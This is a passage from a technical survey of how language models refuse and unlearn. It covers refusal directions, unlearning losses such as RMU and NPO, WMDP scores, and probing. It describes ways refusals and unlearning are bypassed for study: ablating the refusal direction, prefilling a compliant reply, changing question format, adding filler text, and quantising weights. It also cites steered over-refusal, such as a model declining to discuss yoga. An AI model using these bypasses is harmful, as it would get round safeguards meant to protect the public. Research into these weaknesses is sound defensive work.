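*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives the gradient for the first token of the reply in a refusal training step. For each possible token, the gradient with respect to its score is its current probability, minus 1 if it is the token that opens the refusal. Suppose the model would begin its reply to a request with "The" 60% of the time and with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 10% of the time. The gradients are 0.6 and −0.9, so the step lowers the score of "The" and raises that of "I". This makes the opening of an answer less likely after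 that request, but it doesn't target the facts that would have followed.

Preference optimisation, another common method, shows the model a preferred reply and a rejected one, and lowers the odds of the rejected one. If the rejected reply contains a dangerous answer, that text becomes less likely, but only as a reply to that request.

Training could still damage stored facts by accident, because it changes weights that many tasks share. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for such damage by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. The researchers copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, and recorded where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 0.998. Activations copied from the base model also nearly always worked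 in the post-trained one, so the old representations were still usable. The statements were about harmless facts, such as which country a city is in, so this is only indirect evidence about dangerous knowledge.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token of the request as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These are its activations. A direction is another list of the same length, and the strength of an activation along it is the dot product of the two, with the direction scaled to length one. Researchers find a candidate for refusal by averaging the activations for many harmful requests, doing the same for harmless ones, and subtracting:

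r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

If each activation had only two numbers, the average might be (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), which becomes the direction (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. The average strength along this direction is 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. The second number, which might reflect the length of the request, cancels out because its average is the same for both.

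A difference between averages doesn't prove that the direction controls anything, so researchers also have to change its strength and observe the replies. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this test in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, removing one direction largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening that direction made it refuse harmless ones. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

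Removing the refusal direction left other abilities largely intact. The main exception was performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Gemma 2 9B's score on this test fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

Removing a model's refusal direction doesn't teach it any chemistry, so if its answers then contain correct dangerous details, those details were already in the weights. But Arditi and colleagues scored whether the answers were unsafe. An unsafe answer can be wrong, or it can require no special knowledge, as with one of their examples, a defamatory article about a US president. A model may also fail to answer for reasons other than refusal. In one unlearned model, removing refusal did not restore the lost knowledge.

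### What researchers have revised since

The single direction turned out to be a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages, and found several that control refusal. Some form a cone, which is the set of all mixtures

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

with no negative λ, where the b's are perpendicular directions. Every direction inside the cone controls refusal, and the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions. They also found directions that work independently. Being perpendicular is not enough for this, because later layers can mix two perpendicular signals, so they required that suppressing one direction leave the other's effect unchanged.

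*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, one direction describes refusals of harmful requests well across many kinds of input. Mistaken refusals of safe requests vary with the task, for example between translation and sentiment analysis.

These results describe how the block is structured. If refusal depends on several independent directions, an attacker has more directions to suppress, but the model may know as much about the refused subject as before.

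*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, comes closer to the question of knowledge. They found that at the end of the user's request, the model's activations group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse. The harmfulness and refusal directions barely overlap. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is around 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI.

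Both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can produce refusals, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test to separate them. They gave the model a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Further training that made models comply with harmful requests left their internal judgement of harm largely unchanged.

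A model's knowledge that a request is harmful therefore remains when the model stops refusing. This is different from knowing how to carry out the request, since a model can recognise a question about nerve agents as dangerous without knowing the chemistry. Zhao and colleagues applied the finding to defence by building a detector from the model's own judgement of harm. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that the two directions work together, which makes the block more robust.

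Two other studies from 2026 link the structure of refusal to training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: on example replies, on example replies with reasoning about safety, and by preference optimisation. On one set of adversarial prompts, the resulting Llama models gave harmful replies 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2% of the time, respectively. In the Llama model trained on example replies alone, a single attention head had the largest effect on refusal, while after preference optimisation the effect was spread over many components. However, the preference-optimised Llama model still failed on 21.8% of a second set of adversarial prompts, and the preference-optimised Gemma model refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The researchers conclude that no method combined refusal without fragile points, intact general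 ability, and behaviour that small edits could correct.

Labunets links concentration to the wording of the refusals. Stable rank is a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals

1 / f_max,

where f_max is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. If all of them begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If 16 openings are equally common, it is 16. Labunets fine-tuned a model with one billion weights to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings. More openings gave a less concentrated refusal mechanism, which held up better when Labunets suppressed its main direction. The experiment scored refusals and did not check what the model still knew about chemistry, so it too concerns only the strength of the block.

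### The same question with and without answer options

Asking a model the same question in two formats gives more direct evidence of what it knows. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to measure knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Epifantsev and colleagues gave these questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in the usual format and told the models to reply with a single letter. They then removed the options, reworded the 830 questions that needed it, and had Llama answer each question ten times and Qwen eight times.

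Without answer options, Llama refused in 10.1% of its replies and Qwen in 1.3%. Both models almost never refused when given options and the instruction. Llama was then about as accurate on questions it had refused in at least six of ten attempts as on questions it had never refused, and in several subject areas it was as accurate or more accurate on the refused ones. How often Llama refused a question gave almost no indication of whether it could pick the correct answer.

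The question format also affected the model's computation, as shown by a tool that estimates at each layer which token the model will output. In Llama, the correct letter in multiple-choice questions became likely quite suddenly between layers 15 and 18. In open questions, the opening of a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11. For questions that were mostly refused, the activations had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format but less than 0.04 in the multiple-choice format, compared with about 0.03 for harmless requests.

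The options alone do not explain the difference. When Llama was given the options without the instruction to answer with a single letter, the probability that its reply would open like a refusal was still around 0.5 on questions it usually refused. Adding the instruction lowered this to about 0.05. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter raised the probability of refusal slightly, from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling heads did not bring refusal back in Qwen, which also refused too few questions for a firm comparison of directions, so the evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from Llama.

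Picking an answer is also easier than producing one, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without knowing the right one. The study therefore shows that the model is no less familiar with the questions it refuses than with others, but not that it could write out each answer unaided.

An invented example shows how a benchmark can mistake refusal for ignorance. Suppose model A knows the answers to 70% of the questions and refuses 40% of them regardless of what it knows. Model B knows 42% and never refuses. If wrong answers and refusals both count as failures, each scores 42% on open questions. With four options, no refusals and random guessing where the model doesn't know, A scores

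0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 77.5%,

while B scores 56.5%. A developer who looked only at the open questions might conclude that A had lost as much knowledge as B lacks.

The reverse mistake is to credit a model with good refusals when it doesn't know the answer. The wording of a refusal is a poor guide to its cause, and internal signals can mislead too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests, such as requests for the phone numbers of a nonexistent person and a real one. In six models, the activation directions for "I don't know" and "I won't" had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations also recognised refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. A strong signal along the shared direction therefore doesn't show why a model is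 declining, although the two kinds of refusal differed more clearly in later layers.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting results on open-ended questions alongside multiple-choice scores. Open-ended questions test whether a model will refuse in ordinary use. Multiple-choice questions are a harder test of whether knowledge has been removed, because refusal can't hide knowledge the model still has. A high multiple-choice score is strong evidence against removal, but it doesn't mean the model would give the same information to a user who asked for it.

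### Would a sturdier refusal be as good as removal?

Removing the knowledge as well may seem unnecessary if refusal can be spread over many independent mechanisms. The best case for this view is *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, in which Coalson and Hong (2026) train a model in ten rounds. In each round they find a direction that controls refusal, disable it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse anyway, which forces it to build a new mechanism.

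This cut the share of harmful replies to adversarial prompts from about 28% to 1.6%, averaged over five models and six kinds of attack. In Llama-3-8B, the share rose only from 0% to 1% when the researchers disabled all ten directions. It rose to 97% in a comparison model whose training had disabled only the latest direction in each round.

Such a refusal may work as well as removal against someone who can only type questions. In one respect it works better, because a model that refuses can also decline when the user's prompt supplies the information that removal would have deleted.

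But the training method is designed to keep the knowledge. Its loss has a second term, which penalises any change in the model's replies to harmless requests:

L = L_refuse + λ Σ_t KL(original model ‖ new model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's next-token predictions have moved from the original's. The term is included because users want a model that still helps with ordinary chemistry. It also means that adding more refusal mechanisms does not reduce the information in the weights.

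The block also failed against an attack that the ten rounds had not covered. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time, although it had resisted adversarial prompts best, with an average of 0.5%. Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to the new attack at most 5.5% of the time, and training against it might fix the weakness. But developers would still have to anticipate each attack, and anyone who can download the weights can also train the model to comply.

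## What do unlearning methods change in a language model?

Unlearning methods mostly change how a language model responds to certain texts. Each method fine-tunes a trained model to minimise a loss, a number computed from the model's outputs or activations on chosen texts. None of the losses below measures what someone could still extract from the weights, so training can reach a low loss by blocking access to the knowledge without removing it. Barez and colleagues write that such methods "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities".

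### Making the answer less likely

Ordinary training raises the probability p(y | x) of a text y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

L_GA = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set.

Gradient ascent rewards the model for making the recorded answer unlikely, in the hope of roughly reversing the original training. But the loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of the probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple classifier, each step lowers the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives that answer. The push grows from 0.4 when p is 0.6 to 0.999 when p is 0.001, so training pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving. In their experiments with a language model, general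 ability soon collapsed and the output turned to gibberish.

Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

L_GD = −L_forget + α L_retain,

where both terms on the right are ordinary prediction losses. It rewards poor prediction of the forget set and good prediction of the retain set. With α at zero, it is gradient ascent again.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. It compares the answer's probability with its probability in the original model:

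L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β).

This also rewards a low probability for the recorded answer, but the loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight,

2 p_new^β / (p_new^β + p_old^β),

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the answer has ten tokens, each now ten times less likely than before. The whole answer is then 10¹⁰ times less likely, and the weight has dropped to 0.18. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the weights drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

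These losses depend only on the probability the model gives to particular texts. A model that still has 1948 in its weights, but gives it almost no probability after a question about the WHO, scores as well as one that has lost the year. It can even score better than a model that never learned the year, because that model might still give 1948 a probability of 2% as a plausible guess, and the forgetting terms reward going far below that. Zhang and colleagues also warn that moving further from the original model on the forget set is not necessarily better.

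"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, so the researchers could train a comparison model that never saw the ones to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term kept general ability largely intact while giving answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the comparison model's. This is a good result for behaviour, but the test compared the models' outputs, not their weights.

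### Training on a different answer

Another approach replaces the true answer y with a substitute ỹ and trains the model to produce it:

L = −average of log p(ỹ | x).

This method rewards the model for giving a substitute answer. If that answer is "I don't know", the method is refusal training with different wording. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

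The substitute can also be false. Deeb and Roger turned each wrong option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and trained the model on all of them. With four options, a model that learned these statements perfectly would give each wrong answer a probability of one third and the right answer zero. As in the WHO example, anyone who saw those probabilities could find the right answer by elimination. In practice, the method reduced accuracy less than gradient difference or RMU did.

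### Scrambling and rerouting activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for hazardous knowledge. They choose one layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. If a(t) is the layer's activation for token t and a_old(t) is the original model's, the loss is

L = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖a(t) − a_old(t)‖² on the retain set,

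where c is a scaling factor, usually large. The first term rewards the model for turning every piece of hazardous text into the same meaningless vector, which later layers struggle to process. The second rewards unchanged activations on ordinary text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the aim as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving the others as they were.

RMU comes closest to an objective that requires removal. If its first term reached zero, the chosen layer's activations would carry no information about the hazardous text. But this applies to only one layer's activations, and training changes the weights of only three layers. Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers, so 29 keep their old weights and whatever facts those weights hold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The model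 also has to recognise hazardous text in order to scramble its activations only on that text. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that much of RMU's effect comes from noise the model adds when it detects a harmful context.

Circuit breaking uses a similar idea to stop harmful replies in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train on harmful replies, often without the request that would have triggered a refusal. This lets training reach the activations that matter once an attacker has got past the refusal. The loss is

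L = c₁ max(0, cos(a_old, a_new)) + c₂ ‖a_old − a_new‖,

with the first term computed on harmful text and the second on the retain set. At the start only the first term counts, and by the end the two coefficients are equal. The first term rewards activations perpendicular to the original ones, so that later layers can't continue the harmful reply.

A perpendicular activation can still contain all the original information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the trained model turns it into (−b, a). The dot product is −ab + ba = 0 for every input, so the first term is at its minimum, but reversing the rotation recovers both numbers. (−a, −b) would also minimize this term, because the loss treats every negative cosine as zero. Training may not produce transformations this simple, but the loss scores them as highly as erasure.

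The method works well as a block. In Llama-3-8B, it cut the average rate of harmful replies from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine kinds of attack and a condition with no attack. The rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% when the attacker supplied the opening of a compliant reply, the attack that defeated Coalson and Hong's refusal training on the same model. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues measured compliance, so these figures don't show what the model still knew.

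### What a fall to chance on WMDP means

Safety researchers usually test unlearning on the WMDP benchmark. To create it, Li and colleagues mapped the steps by which someone might develop a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Experts then wrote questions about knowledge that would help at those steps. They left out the most sensitive information and asked instead about its precursors, its components and closely related information. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

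Each question has four options, and the scoring program records as the answer whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability. So even a model that would otherwise write nonsense gives an answer, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on biology before RMU and 31.2% afterwards. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 52% of the answers before and about 8% after. The biology section has more than a thousand questions, so the remaining six points above chance are unlikely to be luck, but they may come from ruling out some options rather than knowing the answers.

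The table includes LLMU, an earlier method that combines gradient ascent with substitute answers and a retain term. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge that also has four answer options per question.

| Model and treatment | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, untreated | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
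| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, untreated | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untreated | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

When a model's score on a multiple-choice test falls to chance after unlearning, the model can no longer get from a question to the correct letter in its usual way. The knowledge may be gone, but the model may instead be scrambling anything that looks hazardous, or it may be broken. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. That inference is reasonable for a model that hasn't undergone unlearning, but it is circular for one trained to do badly on this kind of text, because the test is supposed to establish whether the knowledge is gone.

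Li and colleagues also tried GCG, an automated search for adversarial prompts, on one biology and one cybersecurity question. It extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours. But two prompts are a small sample, and Deeb and Roger cite later work in which hand-crafted attacks extracted harmful information from RMU models.

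### Damage that looks like forgetting

A model that has lost the ability to answer anything would also score about 25% on WMDP. Unlearning can also damage a model without removing much of the targeted knowledge. LLMU reduced Zephyr's conversation score to the lowest possible value but left most of its biology score intact. Developers therefore include a retain set in the training loss and also use one to check separately for damage. Deeb and Roger, for example, based their main results on models whose retain accuracy had fallen by no more than 5%.

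A retain term can also improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 in NPO, the model's answers about the forgotten authors came closer to those of the comparison model. They suspect the term preserves the form of an answer, so the model writes a fluent sentence with the wrong details instead of gibberish. Raising the weight to 5 weakened the forgetting.

The protection depends on what the retain set contains. Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia text because RMU worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. Its overall MMLU score fell by one point, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss these drops. The loss could hurt defenders as well as attackers, and Barez and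 colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may also fail to avoid them in its own work. For chemistry, Li and colleagues were unsure that the benefits of unlearning would outweigh such losses, so they used WMDP's chemistry questions only for measurement.

Deeb and Roger could often recover answers through further training even when the unlearning had used no retain term. This suggests that the retain term, which penalises changes to the model, is not the only thing that prevents removal.

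### Changing only the question

If a model no longer has the knowledge, changing the format of a question should not recover it. Deeb and Roger cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which changing the question format recovered some of the information from a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. Deeb and Roger's own tests suggest that some unlearning methods depend more on format than others. Gradient difference worked best when the unlearning and the test both used multiple-choice questions. RMU worked better when the unlearning texts covered the right subject but not necessarily the tested facts.

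Another test is to ask the model for something that follows from the forgotten fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests six unlearning methods this way on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. It has six kinds of indirect question, based on facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and human reviewers judged nearly all of a sample to be sound.

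| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain of facts | The continent where a person held citizenship, without naming the country |
| Rule applied to a case | Harry Potter's task as a Quidditch Seeker |
| Reasoning backwards | What follows if all Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X does not |
| Elimination | Who the Minister is, if not Scrimgeour |
| Another name | A fact about someone under an alias |
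| Shared property | What two owls have in common |

Qian and colleagues define forget quality as

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

The drop in accuracy after unlearning varied widely with the kind of question. On Llama, gradient ascent scored 72.0% on direct questions but only 33.3% on elimination. Task vectors scored 63.5% on chains of facts and 27.6% on backward reasoning. Attention shifting, which trains a model to attend less to important words in the forget set, scored −43.9% on backward reasoning, meaning that accuracy rose after unlearning.

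The backward-reasoning results need careful interpretation. The example question in the table gives the premises needed to answer it, so somebody who had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that X is not one of his students. Any other questions with this flaw test logic as well as memory.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the answers in three ways. They sampled five replies and counted one correct reply as a success, repeated key words in the prompt, or rounded the weights to four-bit precision. Their recovery rate is

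correct answers after the recovery attempt / questions that the model had apparently forgotten.

This measure involves no further training, unlike Deeb and Roger's measure of the same name. The table shows the percentage recovered, averaged across the three recovery techniques, for direct questions first and indirect questions second. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of a sensitive answer.

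| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 60 / 69 | 35 / 36 | 85 / 89 |
| NPO | 54 / 58 | 46 / 44 | 53 / 57 |
| Task vectors | 28 / 36 | 33 / 40 | 40 / 44 |
| PALU | 3 / 7 | 48 / 60 | 16 / 29 |
| RMU | 64 / 71 | 32 / 29 | 27 / 33 |
| Attention shifting | 71 / 59 | 89 / 88 | 30 / 32 |

Indirect questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of the 54 comparisons, with two ties. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses direct retrieval of a fact and leaves its connections to other facts intact. But the difference is modest, with average recovery rates of 48.9% for indirect questions and 45.2% for direct ones. Guessing may explain some of it, because a continent is easier to guess than a country. A model that guesses the continent correctly 30% of the time would get it right at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. Repeated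 guessing can't be the whole explanation, since indirect questions also had the higher rate in 14 of 18 comparisons after rounding, where the model had only one attempt. A control model that never learned the facts would show how much guessing contributes, but the benchmark results don't include one.

The recovery of direct answers is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. Rounding the weights brought back between 78% and 89% of the apparently forgotten answers after gradient ascent and NPO, across all three models and both kinds of question. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, for example, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5 and erases the change. Rounding adds no facts, so apart from lucky guesses, the answers that returned must still have been in the weights.

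Low recovery can again be a sign that unlearning damaged the model. PALU resisted recovery best on Llama, but the model kept only about half of its original score on a set of reasoning tests. RMU kept 99% of that score but left much more of the knowledge recoverable. None of the six methods combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

### Why blocking may be enough

These methods need far less compute than retraining, and developers can apply them to a finished model. Zhang and colleagues ran their TOFU experiments on two graphics processors. RMU updates three layers, and circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights.

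Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for closed models, whose users can send prompts and sometimes fine-tune through the provider's service but never receive the weights. Filtering the original training data can't remove hazardous knowledge that a customer later adds by fine-tuning, but the provider can run unlearning again before making the fine-tuned model available. The provider can also give approved virologists and security researchers access to the original model, so they can still use the removed knowledge for legitimate work.

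Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, and that removing it is a stronger condition. But they caution that developers find it difficult to measure how hard the information is to reach, and tend to overestimate a model's resistance to adversarial prompts. The case for blocking is weaker for open-weight models. Li and colleagues say that unlearning before release would stop people from misusing an unmodified model, but doesn't address attackers who train the knowledge back in.

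## What can a model's internal activations show about what it still knows?

A model's activations can show that it still has knowledge it no longer expresses, but they can't show that the knowledge is gone. They reflect only what the model computes from its weights for one input, so a researcher who finds nothing may have used the wrong prompt, layer or measuring tool.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

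A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a model has learned to reply "I don't know" to every question about the WHO, and each activation at one layer consists of two numbers. True statements about the WHO produce (3, 1) and (2, 4), and false ones produce (−2, 1) and (−3, 4). A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero sorts all four correctly. If it also correctly sorts statements it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about which statements are true, even though the model's replies are all the same.

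*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes a probing test for WMDP. A probe is trained on half of the questions to predict which of the four answers is correct, then tested on the other half, where guessing would score 25%. The probe isn't trained on the answers to the second half, so a score well above 25% suggests that they came from the model. This probe uses the scores the model gives to possible output tokens, whereas most probes use earlier layers.

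What a probe finds can depend heavily on the layer it reads. In *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a probe at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, but in later layers the information either disappears or stops being linearly separable. Activations can also be more informative than the model's answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted to activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) included activation readings among its tests and found preserved knowledge in a model that had undergone unlearning of Harry Potter.

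### Controls for a successful probe

A high score can come from the probe instead of the model. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on a thousand training examples, even random ones. Testing on new examples catches most of this, but not if the same words appear in both sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their remedy is a control task that gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The model can't have encoded labels that someone has just made up, so any success on the control task is due to the probe. They then calculate

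selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of only 3 points. If it scored 60% on the control, the selectivity would be 35 points, and the 95% would be much better evidence about the model. When Hewitt and Liang used probes to identify parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

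*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task may be too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation. Selectivity is still a standard measure, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to check a probe, but its reliability depends on the quality of the control task.

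Useful controls for a knowledge probe include anything else that might separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model knew a fact before it had written anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.953, meaning it ranked a known fact above an unknown one about 95% of the time. With shuffled labels, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and the popularity of the question's subject gave at most 0.60. The probe therefore detected something about the model's knowledge, but only whether the model knew an answer, not what the answer was.

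In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on activations was at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt at predicting whether an answer would be correct. Most of the probe's apparent success could therefore have come from differences in how hard the questions were.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that had learned to keep a word secret. In some settings a probe identified the secret word almost perfectly, while the model's own output layer did not rank it highly. But the probe chose among only five words, and it may have recognised traces of the fine-tuning instead of the word itself.

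### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe's failure to find knowledge in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model has lost it. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, yet people can still extract the hazardous knowledge with adversarial prompts. They conclude that linear probes may find information in the activations but aren't powerful enough to detect it in the weights. The probes probably fail because they read activations that RMU has already scrambled. A prompt that doesn't trigger the scrambling lets the model use the same weights normally.

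*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports this kind of change in models treated with ELM, another unlearning method. Probes at each layer recovered little knowledge at first, but their accuracy rose when the researchers added irrelevant Hindi text to the prompt. With that text, the model answered 57.3% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The weights were the same in both tests, so the knowledge must still have been in the model during the first test.

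The same study's probes found no sign of remaining knowledge in the RMU model. Only 40% of the model's answers were in the required format, and about 40% of those were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. This above-chance accuracy hints at remaining knowledge, but the model may have followed the format mainly on questions that were easier for it.

### Provable erasure from activations

*LEACE* (2023) edits activations while a model runs so that linear probes are guaranteed to fail. It was designed for studying models and reducing bias, not for making them forget facts. Let X be an activation and Z its label, such as true or false. X "linearly guards" Z if no linear predictor b + AX has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used. Researchers normally train linear probes with convex losses.

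The central theorem is that activations X linearly guard labels Z, meaning no linear predictor of Z from X beats a constant guess, if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. Suppose first that the averages are equal. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction for the average activation, which is the same for every class. The predictor can therefore do no better than making that one prediction every time. Conversely, suppose a constant guess is the best linear predictor under the usual classification loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights A must then be zero, which forces the averages to be equal.

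LEACE makes the averages equal with

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, this one changes the activations least on average. For a concept with two labels, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, it removes at most one direction after rescaling.

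This reduces usable information, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues define it, to zero when V contains only linear predictors. A nonlinear predictor may still recover everything. Suppose true statements produce activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and false ones produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), so the theorem's condition is already met and LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so the activations still carry the full bit of information about whether a statement is true.

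In this example, a simple linear rule that calls a statement true when its two numbers add up to more than 1 is correct in three of the four cases. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses, not the share of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a similar warning about rankings, which some linear scores can still get partly right when the averages are equal.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the weights. Anyone who can switch off the edit gets the original activations back, and later layers can add the concept again from their own weights. *LEACE* therefore repeats the edit at every layer to erase a concept from the whole network. Even then, the averages come from a particular set of texts and may differ on other prompts, such as those with Hindi filler.

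### Moving activations between models

A stronger test than reading an activation is to put it into another model and see whether that model can use it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a "retain" model that never trained on the forget set. At one layer at a time, they copy activations from the retain model into the original and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer drops. They then do the same with the unlearned model. The share of knowledge erased at that layer is

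drop caused by the unlearned model / drop caused by the retain model,

limited to values between 0 and 1. Their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) averages this over the layers where the retain model causes a noticeable drop, and gives more weight to those where the drop is larger.

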